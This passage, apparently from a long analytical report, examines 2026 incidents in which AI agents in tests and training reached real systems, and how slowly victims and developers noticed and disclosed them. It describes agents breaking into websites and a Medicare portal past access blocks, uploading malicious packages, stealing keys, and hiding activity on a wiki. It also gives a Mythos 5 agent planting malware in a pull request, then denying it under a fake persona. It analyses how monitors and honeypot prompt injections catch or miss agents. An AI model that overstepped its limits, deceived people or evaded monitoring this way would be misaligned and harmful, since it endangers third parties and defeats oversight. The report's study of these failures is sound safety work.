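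RubyGems, the equivalent registry for the Ruby programming language, had responded similarly to a much larger attack in May. The Hacker News (2026) reported that RubyGems had paused new sign-ups because of hundreds of packages, some carrying working exploits, and that nobody knew who was responsible. According to RubyGems' status notices, copied by IsDown (2026), the registry had blocked the accounts and withdrawn more than 500 packages by 13 May. It reopened sign-ups on 16 May.

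Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents (*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, 2026). They also found that the agents were still using RubyGems in June. A registry can remove packages and block accounts without knowing whose they are, but only the developer can stop the agents, and in May RubyGems did not know which developer to contact.

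### What six runs in 141,006 says about frequency

Six runs in 141,006 is one in 23,501, but this figure can't be read as the chance that a hacking test ends in a real break-in.

The six runs were not independent, since four of them shared a scenario with the same unlucky name and so attacked the same company. Counted by incident, the rate is three in 141,006 runs, or one in 47,002. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only three incidents. If incidents occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.6 to 8.8 incidents, or between one in 228,000 runs and one in 16,000.

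The denominator is a bigger problem. Anthropic counted runs in which Claude *could* have obtained internet access, and did not publish how many actually had a working connection. The chance of a break-in is the product of two numbers:

P(break-in) = P(open connection) × P(break-in, given an open connection)

Suppose only 2,000 of the runs had an open connection. The incident rate among those runs would then be 6 in 2,000, or one in 333, and the overall rate would be low mainly because most of the environments were closed. One mistake in a widely used configuration could open many more of them overnight, and a developer that relied on the overall rate would have no warning.

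The count of six includes only the break-ins that the search found. If the search catches half of the real cases, the best estimate of the true number is 12. Reviewers can measure the share it catches by adding transcripts with known break-ins and counting how many the search flags. Anthropic has not published such a figure. A second reviewer could also look for missed cases. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a review by METR with access to all the transcripts, and it still described that review as planned in a later post about the changes it had made over the following month.

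Irregular estimated that real incidents turned up in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. This is compatible with Anthropic's count but only weakly confirms it, because Irregular was probably counting some of the same incidents.

The review establishes that break-ins happened, that they were uncommon among the runs searched and that Anthropic's routine checks had missed them. It gives little idea of how much harm to expect, since four runs affected one company while a single package ran on 15 systems. If the rate of one in 23,501 were exactly right, a developer that carried out a million such runs would expect about 43 to end in a break-in.

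The review also covered only hacking tests. Such a search would have missed much of the OpenAI activity from May that later came to light, because it happened while agents were doing ordinary tasks, such as filling in a spreadsheet or looking things up on the web. Some of the May activity happened during training.

### Irregular tells OpenAI, and Meta discloses a case

Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that its models had also reached the internet during Irregular's tests and broken into a real website. The timing suggests that Anthropic's message led Irregular to check its work for other clients, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says so.

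The case closely resembled Anthropic's worst one, including a fictional target that shared its name with a real domain. The model exploited a basic flaw, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. If both developers were using the same scenario, their models may have attacked the same company, but neither has named the victim. Irregular paused the tests and found no effect beyond the site's own data.

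OpenAI's account doesn't give the date of the break-in, so readers can't work out from it how long the break-in went undetected. OpenAI writes that affected third parties "were notified", without saying by whom or when. It published the case on 4 August, when Irregular was still auditing its tests and preparing a white paper on how to run them safely.

Meta disclosed an incident in the same week. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, a model Meta was developing had hacked a third party's system after an independent testing company misconfigured its internet access. The article does not name the testing company, but it was probably Irregular, since Irregular had told OpenAI of related incidents involving other labs in the same environment. The article also omits when the break-in happened, who found it and whether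 anyone told the victim.

If Irregular was the company, one contractor's mistake exposed outsiders to models from three developers. A developer that searched its own transcripts would learn nothing about the other two. Searching the contractor's network logs would be more efficient because they would cover all of its clients.

### Outsiders search the public web

Outside researchers do not have a laboratory's transcripts, but agents that write to public websites leave traces there. After the Hugging Face attack, members of Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, searched for such traces. They knew that a sandbox might let agents read web pages but not send anything. But some old software accepts changes through GET requests, which browsers normally use just to fetch pages. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how the researchers asked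 the AI model Kimi K3 which kinds of software had this flaw. It listed early wiki software, including UseModWiki.

This led them to DseWiki, a mostly dormant German wiki for programmers. Reuters reported that in late August they found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents there. Agents had begun posting on 24 May, apparently to share answers to timed research tasks. A human moderator noticed nine days later and cleaned up what looked like spam. Two weeks after that, the agents made about 13,000 edits in one week. The agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made backup copies with names beginning with "ZZZ".

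The moderator detected the problem about 12 weeks before the researchers did, but had no obvious way to tell that the spam came from an AI laboratory. OpenAI was in a better position to identify the source. Reuters's sources, whom Willison quotes, said that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks before the researchers published their report on 4 September. They also said that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged the investigation. It told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in its Hugging Face report.

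That reasonably explains why the report left out the wiki, but not why nobody told the people who ran it. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI had not been in touch. DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up.

Publishing the data helped others search. Within hours, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller had his own AI agent use it to look elsewhere for the same odd names and repeated phrases. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) gave an early count. A day later, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that a volunteer group had found at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. These counts are less certain than Anthropic's. Axios cautions that many of the finds have not been independently confirmed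 and that most have not been traced to any company, because the volunteers can read an agent's posts but cannot see who ran it.

There is better evidence for who carried out the RubyGems attack, although Kitts and colleagues also worked from public packages without OpenAI's transcripts. Many of the packages had "oai" in their names, author fields or email addresses, but this is weak evidence because anyone can type those letters. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, was more convinced because the agents collected similar files with similar tricks to the wiki agents, which OpenAI had confirmed were its own.

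The packages made a documentation website run the agents' code, and some tried to steal RubyGems users' access keys through a flaw that the registry did not fix until July. The researchers do not know whether the theft succeeded. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI responded that the agents' tasks were benign. Trying to steal keys is harmful even if the assigned tasks were benign, as they may well have been.

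Kitts and colleagues reported that OpenAI had not told RubyGems it was responsible. Willison saw two possible explanations: OpenAI had failed to find the attack in its logs, or it had found the attack and kept quiet. Two people familiar with the matter supported the first explanation in a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal in September. They said OpenAI's employees realised their agents were responsible only after Nightingale found the attack. RubyGems had announced the attack publicly on 12 May, 122 days before the attribution was published.

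### May on Hugging Face, in two versions

In September, Wiedermann-Möller also found traces of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face from as early as 13 May, about two months before the July break-in. According to the Reuters story in Claims Journal, the agents took over two users' accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. He and other researchers thought this looked like an attempt to map the network or test it for a way in. They found no evidence that it worked, and neither they nor OpenAI found a link to the July attack. Tom Hegel, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, said the behaviour matched that of OpenAI's agents "to a tee".

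OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the event of 13 May in its August report, but this is only partly right. The report described an agent in a training experiment using one publicly exposed Hugging Face token to look for one protein database file, with no uploads or probing. OpenAI also said it had privately notified Hugging Face about the activity that Wiedermann-Möller flagged, which suggests that his findings contained something new.

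The August report does describe Hugging Face accounts in the plural on 26 May, when agents used exposed tokens to write files and set up small programs that relayed their web requests. Wiedermann-Möller's two accounts may be among these, but the published accounts don't identify them. The dates fit together as follows:

| Date | OpenAI's August report | Outside researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent tries to reach the internet through the package store and fails | |
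| 11 May | No entry | Agents upload hundreds of packages to RubyGems and make test edits on a wiki |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note in the package store asking others for a file | |
| 13 May | An agent uses an exposed Hugging Face token to look for a file | Agents use two Hugging Face accounts to send odd files |
| 24 May | No entry | Agents begin posting on DseWiki |
| 26 May | Agents find six exposed Hugging Face tokens, create a repository and set up relays | |

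OpenAI's table of events lists a file sent to Hugging Face on 26 May as the "earliest confirmed file written to an external platform". If Kitts and colleagues are right, agents had uploaded packages to RubyGems 15 days earlier. If Wiedermann-Möller has the date right, they had also sent files to Hugging Face 13 days earlier.

OpenAI had clearly read records from the week of 11 May, because its report describes events on either side of that date. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff told the Black Hat security conference on 5 August that agents had worked together for months before the attack. OpenAI was probably tracing activity through the package store and the message board, which would lead to Hugging Face but not necessarily to RubyGems. The outsiders started from public traces and found different things.

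Wiedermann-Möller argues that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had caught the probing in May. Perhaps it could have, but only if someone had acted on the warning. OpenAI did catch other signs without preventing the attack. In late May an internal team saw the message board and unauthorised internet access, and in June staff investigated an alert and let the test continue.

### Replaying a new monitor on an old incident

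A developer can also run a new monitor over old transcripts to see whether it would have raised an alarm. OpenAI estimates, for example, that its current reasoning monitor would have paged staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This kind of test differs from other retrospective log reviews because the reviewers already know what is in the logs.

If OpenAI means more than a day before the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face, which came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, the page would have arrived by 04:38 on 10 July. That was before an agent found the 14 exposed Hugging Face tokens, so a quick response could well have protected Hugging Face. But agents took over the Modal customer's application at 08:30 on 9 July, so the page could have come up to 20 hours too late for that customer, depending on how much more than a day OpenAI means.

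Testing a monitor by replaying known cases tends to overstate how well it will do in future. OpenAI says that hindsight improved its reviewers' ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the Hugging Face incident. A monitor built with that knowledge is in effect being tested on cases that informed its design. The next incident may look different, as the wiki posts and RubyGems packages did. Many of the huge number of transcripts from the July attack also came from agents copying one another's methods, so catching hundreds of them is much weaker evidence that a monitor works than catching hundreds of unrelated incidents.

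The published result also leaves out false alarms. A monitor that flagged every run would pass the replay but be useless in practice, because staff would soon stop taking its alerts seriously. To judge the monitor, outsiders would need to know how many harmless runs it flags in an ordinary week.

A fairer test would be to run the August version of the monitor on the RubyGems transcripts, mixed with harmless ones from the same weeks. OpenAI's staff reportedly did not know about the RubyGems attack when they wrote the August report, so they could not have tuned the monitor to detect it.

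The coverage of monitoring matters as much as its accuracy. Before July, OpenAI aimed this kind of monitoring mainly at its employees' use of coding agents, and less at research work such as training and testing. It now wants to cover every workload in which a model has tools. In August, it said it was already monitoring all agentic uses of Astra, then an unreleased model, including during training. In October, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's July monitoring.

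OpenAI aims to notify its staff within 30 minutes after the monitor flags concerning activity. This target does not limit how long an agent can misbehave before the flag. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so OpenAI would pause the work within about an hour of a serious flag, compared with more than five and a half hours on 19 July.

An hour is still a long time given how fast the agents act. On 11 July, Hugging Face's credentials were on the agents' message board 26 minutes after the first leak. The 30-minute notice also goes to OpenAI's security and research staff, but OpenAI has set no similar time limit for telling the organisation under attack.

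## Live monitoring: the UK AI Security Institute's incident, and the cases compared

At AISI, an alarm went off while the test was still running, and staff stopped the agents within the hour. By then a student in Texas had almost certainly spotted the most dangerous of them and posted a public warning, which nobody at AISI saw.

### Three days of activity and one alarm

AISI started the evaluation on Saturday 25 July 2026 to compare a new cyber range with an older one. It tested seven models on the two ranges, in 122 runs altogether. In 10 of those runs, agents acted on the live internet in ways that AISI had not authorised. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

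The worst run lasted about 34.5 hours. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes how the agent searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found a GitHub project whose name matched a keyword from the fictional setting. That project led the agent to a second developer, whose email domain also appeared in the sandbox's record of recently looked-up internet names. Neither developer had any connection to AISI. The agent planned to hide malware in the second developer's software and wait for an automatic update to carry it onto a machine inside the range. This supply-chain attack would also have infected anyone else who installed the software. The agent opened a pull request (a proposed code change) that combined the malware with a working bug fix.

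On the morning of Tuesday 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the pull request. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines.

That hour is counted from the alert. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so detection took about two and a quarter to three and a half days, depending on the exact times.

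The alarm also depended partly on luck. The agent used Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions on new accounts. According to The Hacker News, it failed GitHub's test for human users over Tor, then switched to a different kind of proxy and was not tested. AISI attributes the alert only to the Tor traffic, so an agent that had started with the other proxy might have finished its run uninterrupted. AISI describes the detection as "after the fact" and says that monitoring built to watch the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

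GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions apparently raised no alarm. OpenAI reports that its model reused a GitHub token that the other laboratory's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside network providers. It also made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet, although the setup didn't work. AISI probably found these actions when it reviewed all the runs over the following days.

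Ten runs in 122 is one in 12, far above Anthropic's rate of one in 23,501 in its own tests. The figures measure different things, because AISI counted milder acts such as opening accounts, and all its agents had a working connection. But one would expect a large gap if Anthropic's rate was low mainly because most of its environments were closed.

The Hacker News warns that 17 actions against two is a count, not a rate. AISI did publish how many times it ran each model. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, with both of Sol's actions in that one run. Even this comparison is shaky, because some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI had also given the agents the wrong prompt in a number of runs, which made the task look impossible by legitimate means.

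### A warning on GitHub before the alarm

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, found the pull request while looking for open-source projects to help with. A Reuters story in Carrier Management (2026) reports his version of events. He warned on the project's page that the change contained a hidden "malware dropper", a program that installs other malware. The agent denied it, then posted from a second account, under the name of a German engineer, saying the code was clean.

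Demir began to wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. He ran the code in his own sandbox, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot for a second opinion, and then stood by his warning. The project's maintainer agreed with him and rejected the change "for security reasons".

Demir's public warning falls within the 34.5-hour run in the timeline of AISI's technical report. AISI ended all runs within an hour of its alarm. After the warning, the agent argued, rewrote the code's history, replaced its malware and vouched for itself from the second account. This would hardly fit into an hour, so the warning almost certainly came before AISI's alarm. It is less clear whether the maintainer had also rejected the change by then.

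Demir posted his warning where the maintainer would see it, which protected the project. Neither AISI's post nor the Reuters story mentions Demir or the maintainer reporting the incident to GitHub, the police or a CSIRT. The warning therefore had no way to reach AISI, which could have stopped the agent, and Demir didn't know that AISI was involved.

GitHub also had some warning. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) mentions that GitHub suspended the agent's account for creating several malicious repositories, and that the agent filed an appeal. Like PyPI's removal of the malicious package, the suspension did not stop the agent, which could open another account.

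Demir's caution also mattered. AISI's technical report notes that the agent briefly had access to the sandbox where a suspicious outsider tested its code. That outsider was probably Demir. Running the code on an ordinary laptop would have given the agent access to the laptop itself.

### Notices after the alarm

AISI told OpenAI on Monday 3 August, six days after the alarm and one day before it published its account. It told GitHub at some point before publication, so within seven days of the alarm. The two organisations removed what the agent had left behind and notified the GitHub users it had dealt with. Demir thought he had caught a human hacker until AISI contacted him.

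AISI has not said when it told Anthropic. In a statement quoted by the Australian news agency AAP, Anthropic said it was working with AISI to obtain more details, so it probably did not have the full record when the news broke.

AISI may have held its findings about OpenAI's model for less than six days, because it first had to find the two actions among 122 runs. The case for faster notice is stronger for the people the agent had attacked. Demir's warning on the project's discussion page had already reached the maintainer, but the agent had also sent deceptive emails to the other developer it had found, who had no reason to read that page. Some of the agent's emails carried malicious downloads. The token that GPT-5.6 Sol picked up had also been publicly exposed, so a criminal could have found it.

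AISI said in August that it intended METR to carry out an independent review. In November, AISI was still sharing transcripts with METR, according to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, by AISI's own researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026). METR has published no findings.

### What a live monitor would have had to catch

AISI has since deployed monitoring that watches evaluations as they run. One obvious design would have a second AI model read the agent's written reasoning and raise an alarm when the agent recognises that it is hurting someone. That could have worked in Anthropic's most serious case, but Järviniemi and colleagues give reasons to doubt it would have worked on Mythos 5.

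The researchers rebuilt the incident in a simulation with no internet access. In long tasks, a summary periodically replaces the agent's history, and the researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code. They added statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample. When they also added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in three of 25 samples.

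The researchers also stopped at the same point and asked the model about the maintainer and the scope of the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. It could reach the right answer when asked, but did not act on it during the task. Five other models showed the same gap to a lesser degree.

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning has little to find if the agent never considers whether it is causing real-world harm. Across the models that attacked, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about such harm. A monitor that flagged only runs with this reasoning would have missed at least 43% of the attacks by the model that included it most often and 89% by the model that included it least often.

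The model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was simulated, but its reasons were poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for Anthropic's coding assistant, which a human using the assistant would also have. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's conclusion that its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in Anthropic's incident, because the model's bad reasoning made its actions look justified.

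These results come from simulations, and a model that suspects a simulation may behave differently. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment for that reason. But the original agent also wrote, wrongly, that its targets were simulated.

A monitor that watches actions avoids much of this difficulty. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, which does not require opening email accounts or proposing changes to a stranger's software. An automated monitor could flag those actions regardless of what the agent believed. Even a rule that let agents read web pages but not send anything would have gaps, as the edits to DseWiki showed, though it would have caught the pull request the day it appeared.

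### Cases that surfaced in September

The Australian government also waited months for a warning. On 18 June an OpenAI agent entered a restricted part of a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs it, 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public two weeks after that. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the slow disclosure. Three other government systems may also have been compromised.

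According to the summary in the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* listing, the agent was researching public spending on medicines when it got past repeated access blocks, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. It was not taking a hacking test. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records.

The 84 days include both the time OpenAI took to discover the access and the time it then took to report it. Without the date of discovery, outsiders can't tell which step took too long. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and texts that also show delays in Canberra.

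An experiment suggests one reason such an intrusion might be hard to see from the server. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, built offline copies of reported incidents and ran current models in them. In their version of the Medicare case, five models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions. They never did so in 30 control sessions that lacked the hazard. If the real agent got in that way, the portal would have recorded what looked like a legitimate user. The researchers had no access to the portal's logs, so they couldn't establish whether the agent did this.

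Outside researchers added smaller cases. Nolan reports that agents collected access keys that people had left exposed online and used them to pull data from the FBI's public crime-statistics site. The data was already public, so the keys only let the agents get around limits on automated use. Agents also requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, and those requests left their queries and one person's access key in a public log.

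New evidence also suggests when OpenAI knew of the agents on DseWiki, the German programming wiki. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to outside researchers, the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses tied to OpenAI. The agents had used the wiki for roughly two months from 24 May, so OpenAI staff probably knew by late July, about six weeks before the public did. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but did not say when. A regulator may therefore have heard from OpenAI before the wiki's host did.

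### The cases side by side

The table covers known 2026 cases in which a developer's or evaluator's agents reached outside systems during testing, training or research. "Notice" means notice from the developer or tester.

| Case and start date | First to notice | Detection latency | Notification latency | Channel | Did the victim already know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations in Anthropic's tests, from April | Anthropic, searching old logs | Up to about 16 weeks | 3 days for two; at least 6 for the third | Direct notice | No, for the two reached |
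| Malicious package on PyPI, date unpublished | PyPI's automatic checks | About an hour | Unpublished | Direct notice | Yes, but not whose it was |
| RubyGems, 11 May | RubyGems | About a day | No notice known | Researchers' public report | Yes, but not whose agents |
| Two Hugging Face users' accounts, 13 May | Unclear | Up to four months | Unpublished | Private notice to Hugging Face | Unknown |
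| DseWiki, 24 May | A moderator | 9 days | No notice by 4 September | Researchers and Reuters | Yes, as spam |
| FBI statistics site, school chemistry wiki and others, from May | Outside researchers | Probably weeks to months | No notice known | Researchers' public posts | Unknown |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | Probably OpenAI | At most 84 days | Unknown | Direct notice | Apparently not |
| Modal customer and storage account, 9 July | OpenAI | At least 10 days | Unpublished | Unpublished | Apparently not |
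| Hugging Face, 11 July | Hugging Face | 2 to 6 days | Half a day to a day and a half | Direct contact | Yes, but not whose agents |
| Website in Irregular's test of OpenAI models, date unpublished | Irregular | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unspecified notice | Unknown |
| Outside system in a test of Meta's model, date unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unknown |
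| Open-source project in AISI's test, 25 to 28 July | Demir | Under 34.5 hours; AISI took 2¼ to 3½ days | Up to 7 days | Directly and through GitHub | Yes, but not whose agent |

In five of the 12 rows, somebody outside the laboratory noticed first, within nine days. None of the five is known to have worked out whose agent it was. For them, a developer's notice would mainly have explained an attack they already knew about. The organisations in Anthropic's tests and, it seems, Services Australia most needed to be told that something had happened at all. They waited up to 16 weeks and 84 days respectively.

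Outsiders can calculate the notification latency, or an upper limit on it, for only three rows. Developers have published the times of their agents' actions far more often than they have published when their staff learned of those actions and whom they told.

### Why these cases are a poor sample

The table cannot show how often an average victim notices an intrusion, or whether victims notice faster than developers do. Searches of old logs turn up incidents that nobody caught at the time, so most of the cases that developers found late are ones that victims had already missed.

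The table's delays are also too short, because it can include only cases that have come to light. Suppose ten break-ins happened in June, and victims noticed five within a week while the other five will surface after a year. A table made in December would list only the first five, with an average delay of under a week, although the true average would be about six months. The table above likewise omits any 2026 break-in that takes a year to find, and any that nobody will ever find.

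The disclosure dates are a poor guide to when agents misbehaved. Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and Meta all announced cases within about three weeks of 16 July, although Anthropic's earliest case dated from April. News of one incident led people to look for others, as when OpenAI's announcement prompted a search at Anthropic. AISI's case is an exception, because an alarm went off without anyone searching old records. Laboratories that did not search, or that searched and said nothing, are missing from these disclosures.

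Most of the detailed accounts come from the organisation whose agent caused the trouble. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), which compares the Hugging Face and Anthropic records, therefore says that the failures in both "reportedly" happened. AISI's account is a mild example of how such accounts can be incomplete. AISI wrote that it had "identified this behaviour through our own procedures", which is true of its own discovery. Its post credited the maintainer with catching the malicious code and mentioned a member of the public only for opening it safely. The technical report did record the public warning, but Demir's role became clear only when Reuters interviewed him 16 days later.

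A responsible party might also exaggerate. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful models. That is hard to reconcile with other people's records. Reuters checked Demir's story against archived GitHub messages and emails from the time, and Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion into its systems before it knew that OpenAI was involved.

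Incident catalogues do not solve these problems, because they depend on the same announcements and news stories. Wang and colleagues checked 253 reported agent incidents, most of them unrelated to laboratory tests, against the most detailed source they could find for each. They had to correct 76 records (30%), usually to fix a number, date or model name. Two records contradicted their sources and seven remained unconfirmed. An AI-written summary in OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026) wrongly lists a British government laboratory as the developer of the AI that Demir exposed, which is the most important fact about responsibility. Anthropic had developed the model, and AISI was testing it.

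## Field measurements: how intrusions are usually discovered, and whether a victim can tell whose agent it is

Security companies have counted ordinary intrusions by criminals and spies for years, so these are a better guide than the known agent cases to how often victims notice a break-in.

### Who discovers ordinary break-ins

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the security company's investigations of targeted attacks during 2025. In 52% of them, the victim found evidence of the intrusion first, up from 43% a year earlier. Outsiders told the victim in 34%, and the attackers did in the other 14%. Many of those attackers probably wanted a ransom, since ransomware victims learned of the intrusion from their attackers 44% of the time.

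A laboratory's agent has no reason to send a ransom note, so the relevant cases are those that attackers didn't announce. Victims found 60% of these, and outsiders reported the other 40%. The 60% figure probably overstates how well victims detect intrusions, because some of those who got a ransom note would otherwise have noticed much later or not at all.

The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. It was 9 days when the victim found the intrusion and 25 days when an outsider reported it. Outsiders come first only when the victim has not yet found the intrusion, so the gap doesn't show that they are slow. Spies, and North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs under false pretences, stayed for a median of 122 days.

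Mandiant, part of Google Cloud, sells incident response, and the sample consists of its own cases. In the summary *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), a vice president of the consulting business, reports that the sample is based on more than 500,000 hours of work. The figures include an organisation only if somebody noticed the break-in and the organisation brought in Mandiant. They therefore omit break-ins that nobody found or that victims dealt with alone, and probably include few small organisations. Mandiant also benefits if readers believe that intrusions are hard to see, although the rise in the share that victims found themselves doesn't support that belief.

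The attackers in this sample were also overwhelmingly people. Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year in which AI directly caused breaches, so the figures are a better measure of how alert victims were than of how visible an AI agent would be.

After a long delay, the victim may also have no logs left and have to rely on the developer's account of what the agent did. Mandiant calls 90 days the standard period for keeping logs and recommends keeping them longer. Anthropic's earliest incident happened 12 to 16 weeks before its search in July, so a victim that kept logs for 90 days might have had none from the incident by the time the notice arrived. Services Australia heard about the Medicare portal after 84 days. If it kept logs for 90 days, it would have had six days to save the relevant records.

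### A simple calculation of who notices first

Suppose that several observers could each notice the same break-in, that they do so independently, and that each has a constant daily rate of detection. A rate of 0.10 means that an observer who hasn't yet noticed has roughly a 10% chance of noticing during the next day. If R is the sum of all the rates, the chance that nobody has noticed after *t* days is e^(−Rt), and this gives an average wait of 1/R. At any moment, each observer's chance of being the one who notices is in proportion to its rate. So:

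P(an observer is first) = that observer's rate / R

Expected wait until somebody notices = 1 / R

All the rates in this table are invented.

| Observer | Daily rate (invented) | Expected wait if alone | Chance of being first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected organisation | 0.10 | 10 days | 50% |
| Developer | 0.05 | 20 days | 25% |
| Intermediary | 0.04 | 25 days | 20% |
| Bystander | 0.01 | 100 days | 5% |
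| All four together | 0.20 | 5 days | |

The victim notices first in half of cases, but alone it would take twice as long to notice as the four do together. If the developer doubled its rate to 0.10, the expected wait would fall to four days and the victim's share of first detections would fall from 50% to 40%, even though the victim would be as watchful as before. The share of cases that victims notice first is therefore a poor measure of how good they are at noticing. The rise in Mandiant's figure from 43% to 52% could mean that victims got better at noticing or that outsiders got worse.

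Mandiant's median dwell time was nine days for intrusions that victims found themselves and 25 days for those that outsiders reported. With the constant, independent rates assumed in the calculation, both groups would have the same dwell times, averaging five days. They probably differ because victims with good monitoring find intrusions early, while the others don't find out until somebody tells them.

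These differences matter most when an intrusion is hard for everyone to see. Suppose one in five break-ins falls into a blind spot shared by all four observers, where each one's detection rate drops to a twentieth of its usual value. Those break-ins take an average of 100 days to discover and the rest still take five, so the overall average rises from five days to 24. The median rises only from 3.5 days to 4.8, so readers of a report that gave only the median would miss most of the change. After 30 days, 15% of the break-ins are still undiscovered, compared with 0.25% before.

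A fifth observer with a rate of 0.05 would cut the average from 24 days to about 19 if it had the same blind spot, or to 6.5 days if it kept its full rate in the hidden cases. A moderately good observer that looks at different records can thus reduce the average much more than one that looks at the same records.

Mandiant reports that intruders hide on routers and other devices at the edge of a network, which often can't run the software that monitors ordinary computers. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor installed on such devices, the intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days.

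In the agent cases, a stolen but valid login may have a similar effect, because the agent looks like a customer to both the victim and the cloud host. A shared mistake can also have this effect, as when Anthropic and Irregular both believed their tests were offline.

The assumption of constant rates is also unrealistic. Anthropic's rate was close to zero until 23 July and then very high for a day. A victim's rate probably falls once the agent's run ends, since nothing new appears in the logs. One observer's discovery can also lead to another's, as happened after the Hugging Face break-in.

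### Telling an AI agent from a script or a person

A victim who can tell that the intruder is an AI agent has more options, because a developer may have the transcript and be able to stop the run. Researchers have tried to identify AI agents systematically with honeypots, decoy computers that they leave open to attack.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, ran one of the earliest honeypots for agents. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) adapted an existing decoy that imitates a server with remote login and put it on 10 internet addresses in various countries. They gave it tempting domain names and got it listed on search engines popular with hackers.

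They then hid instructions to AI models in the login message, the output of common commands and some of the files. An agent that obeyed would type a made-up command, "cat8193". In one version it also had to add the name of the first US president. Planting text that a model may mistake for instructions is called prompt injection, and attackers more often use it against AI products.

An ordinary attack script can't follow such instructions, but a curious person can, so the researchers also timed the replies. Their own test agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, typically answered within 1.7 seconds, faster than people can read and type. Most scripts also replied that quickly, so timing alone can't distinguish an AI agent from a script.

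In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential AI agents. One of the eight obeyed the instructions and had a median response time of 1.7 seconds. Another often took more than 10 seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov suspected it was a person playing along.

Eight detections in 8.1 million attempts, or about one in a million, is not a reliable estimate of how common AI attackers were. Reworr and Volkov did not measure error rates in the field, and a detector that wrongly flagged one attempt in a million would have produced about eight detections even with no agents present. A script is unlikely to type "cat8193" by accident, so most false alarms would probably be people. The number of missed agents is harder to guess, because an agent that ignored the instructions would have looked like any other script.

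The 1.7-second time limit is probably out of date too. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares an author with the Palisade work, includes the log of an attack by the Chinese model Kimi K3. The agent left about three to nine seconds between requests while it was writing short texts for a decoy. Writing a paragraph takes longer than typing a command, but a victim who relied on the time limit would have mistaken this agent for a person.

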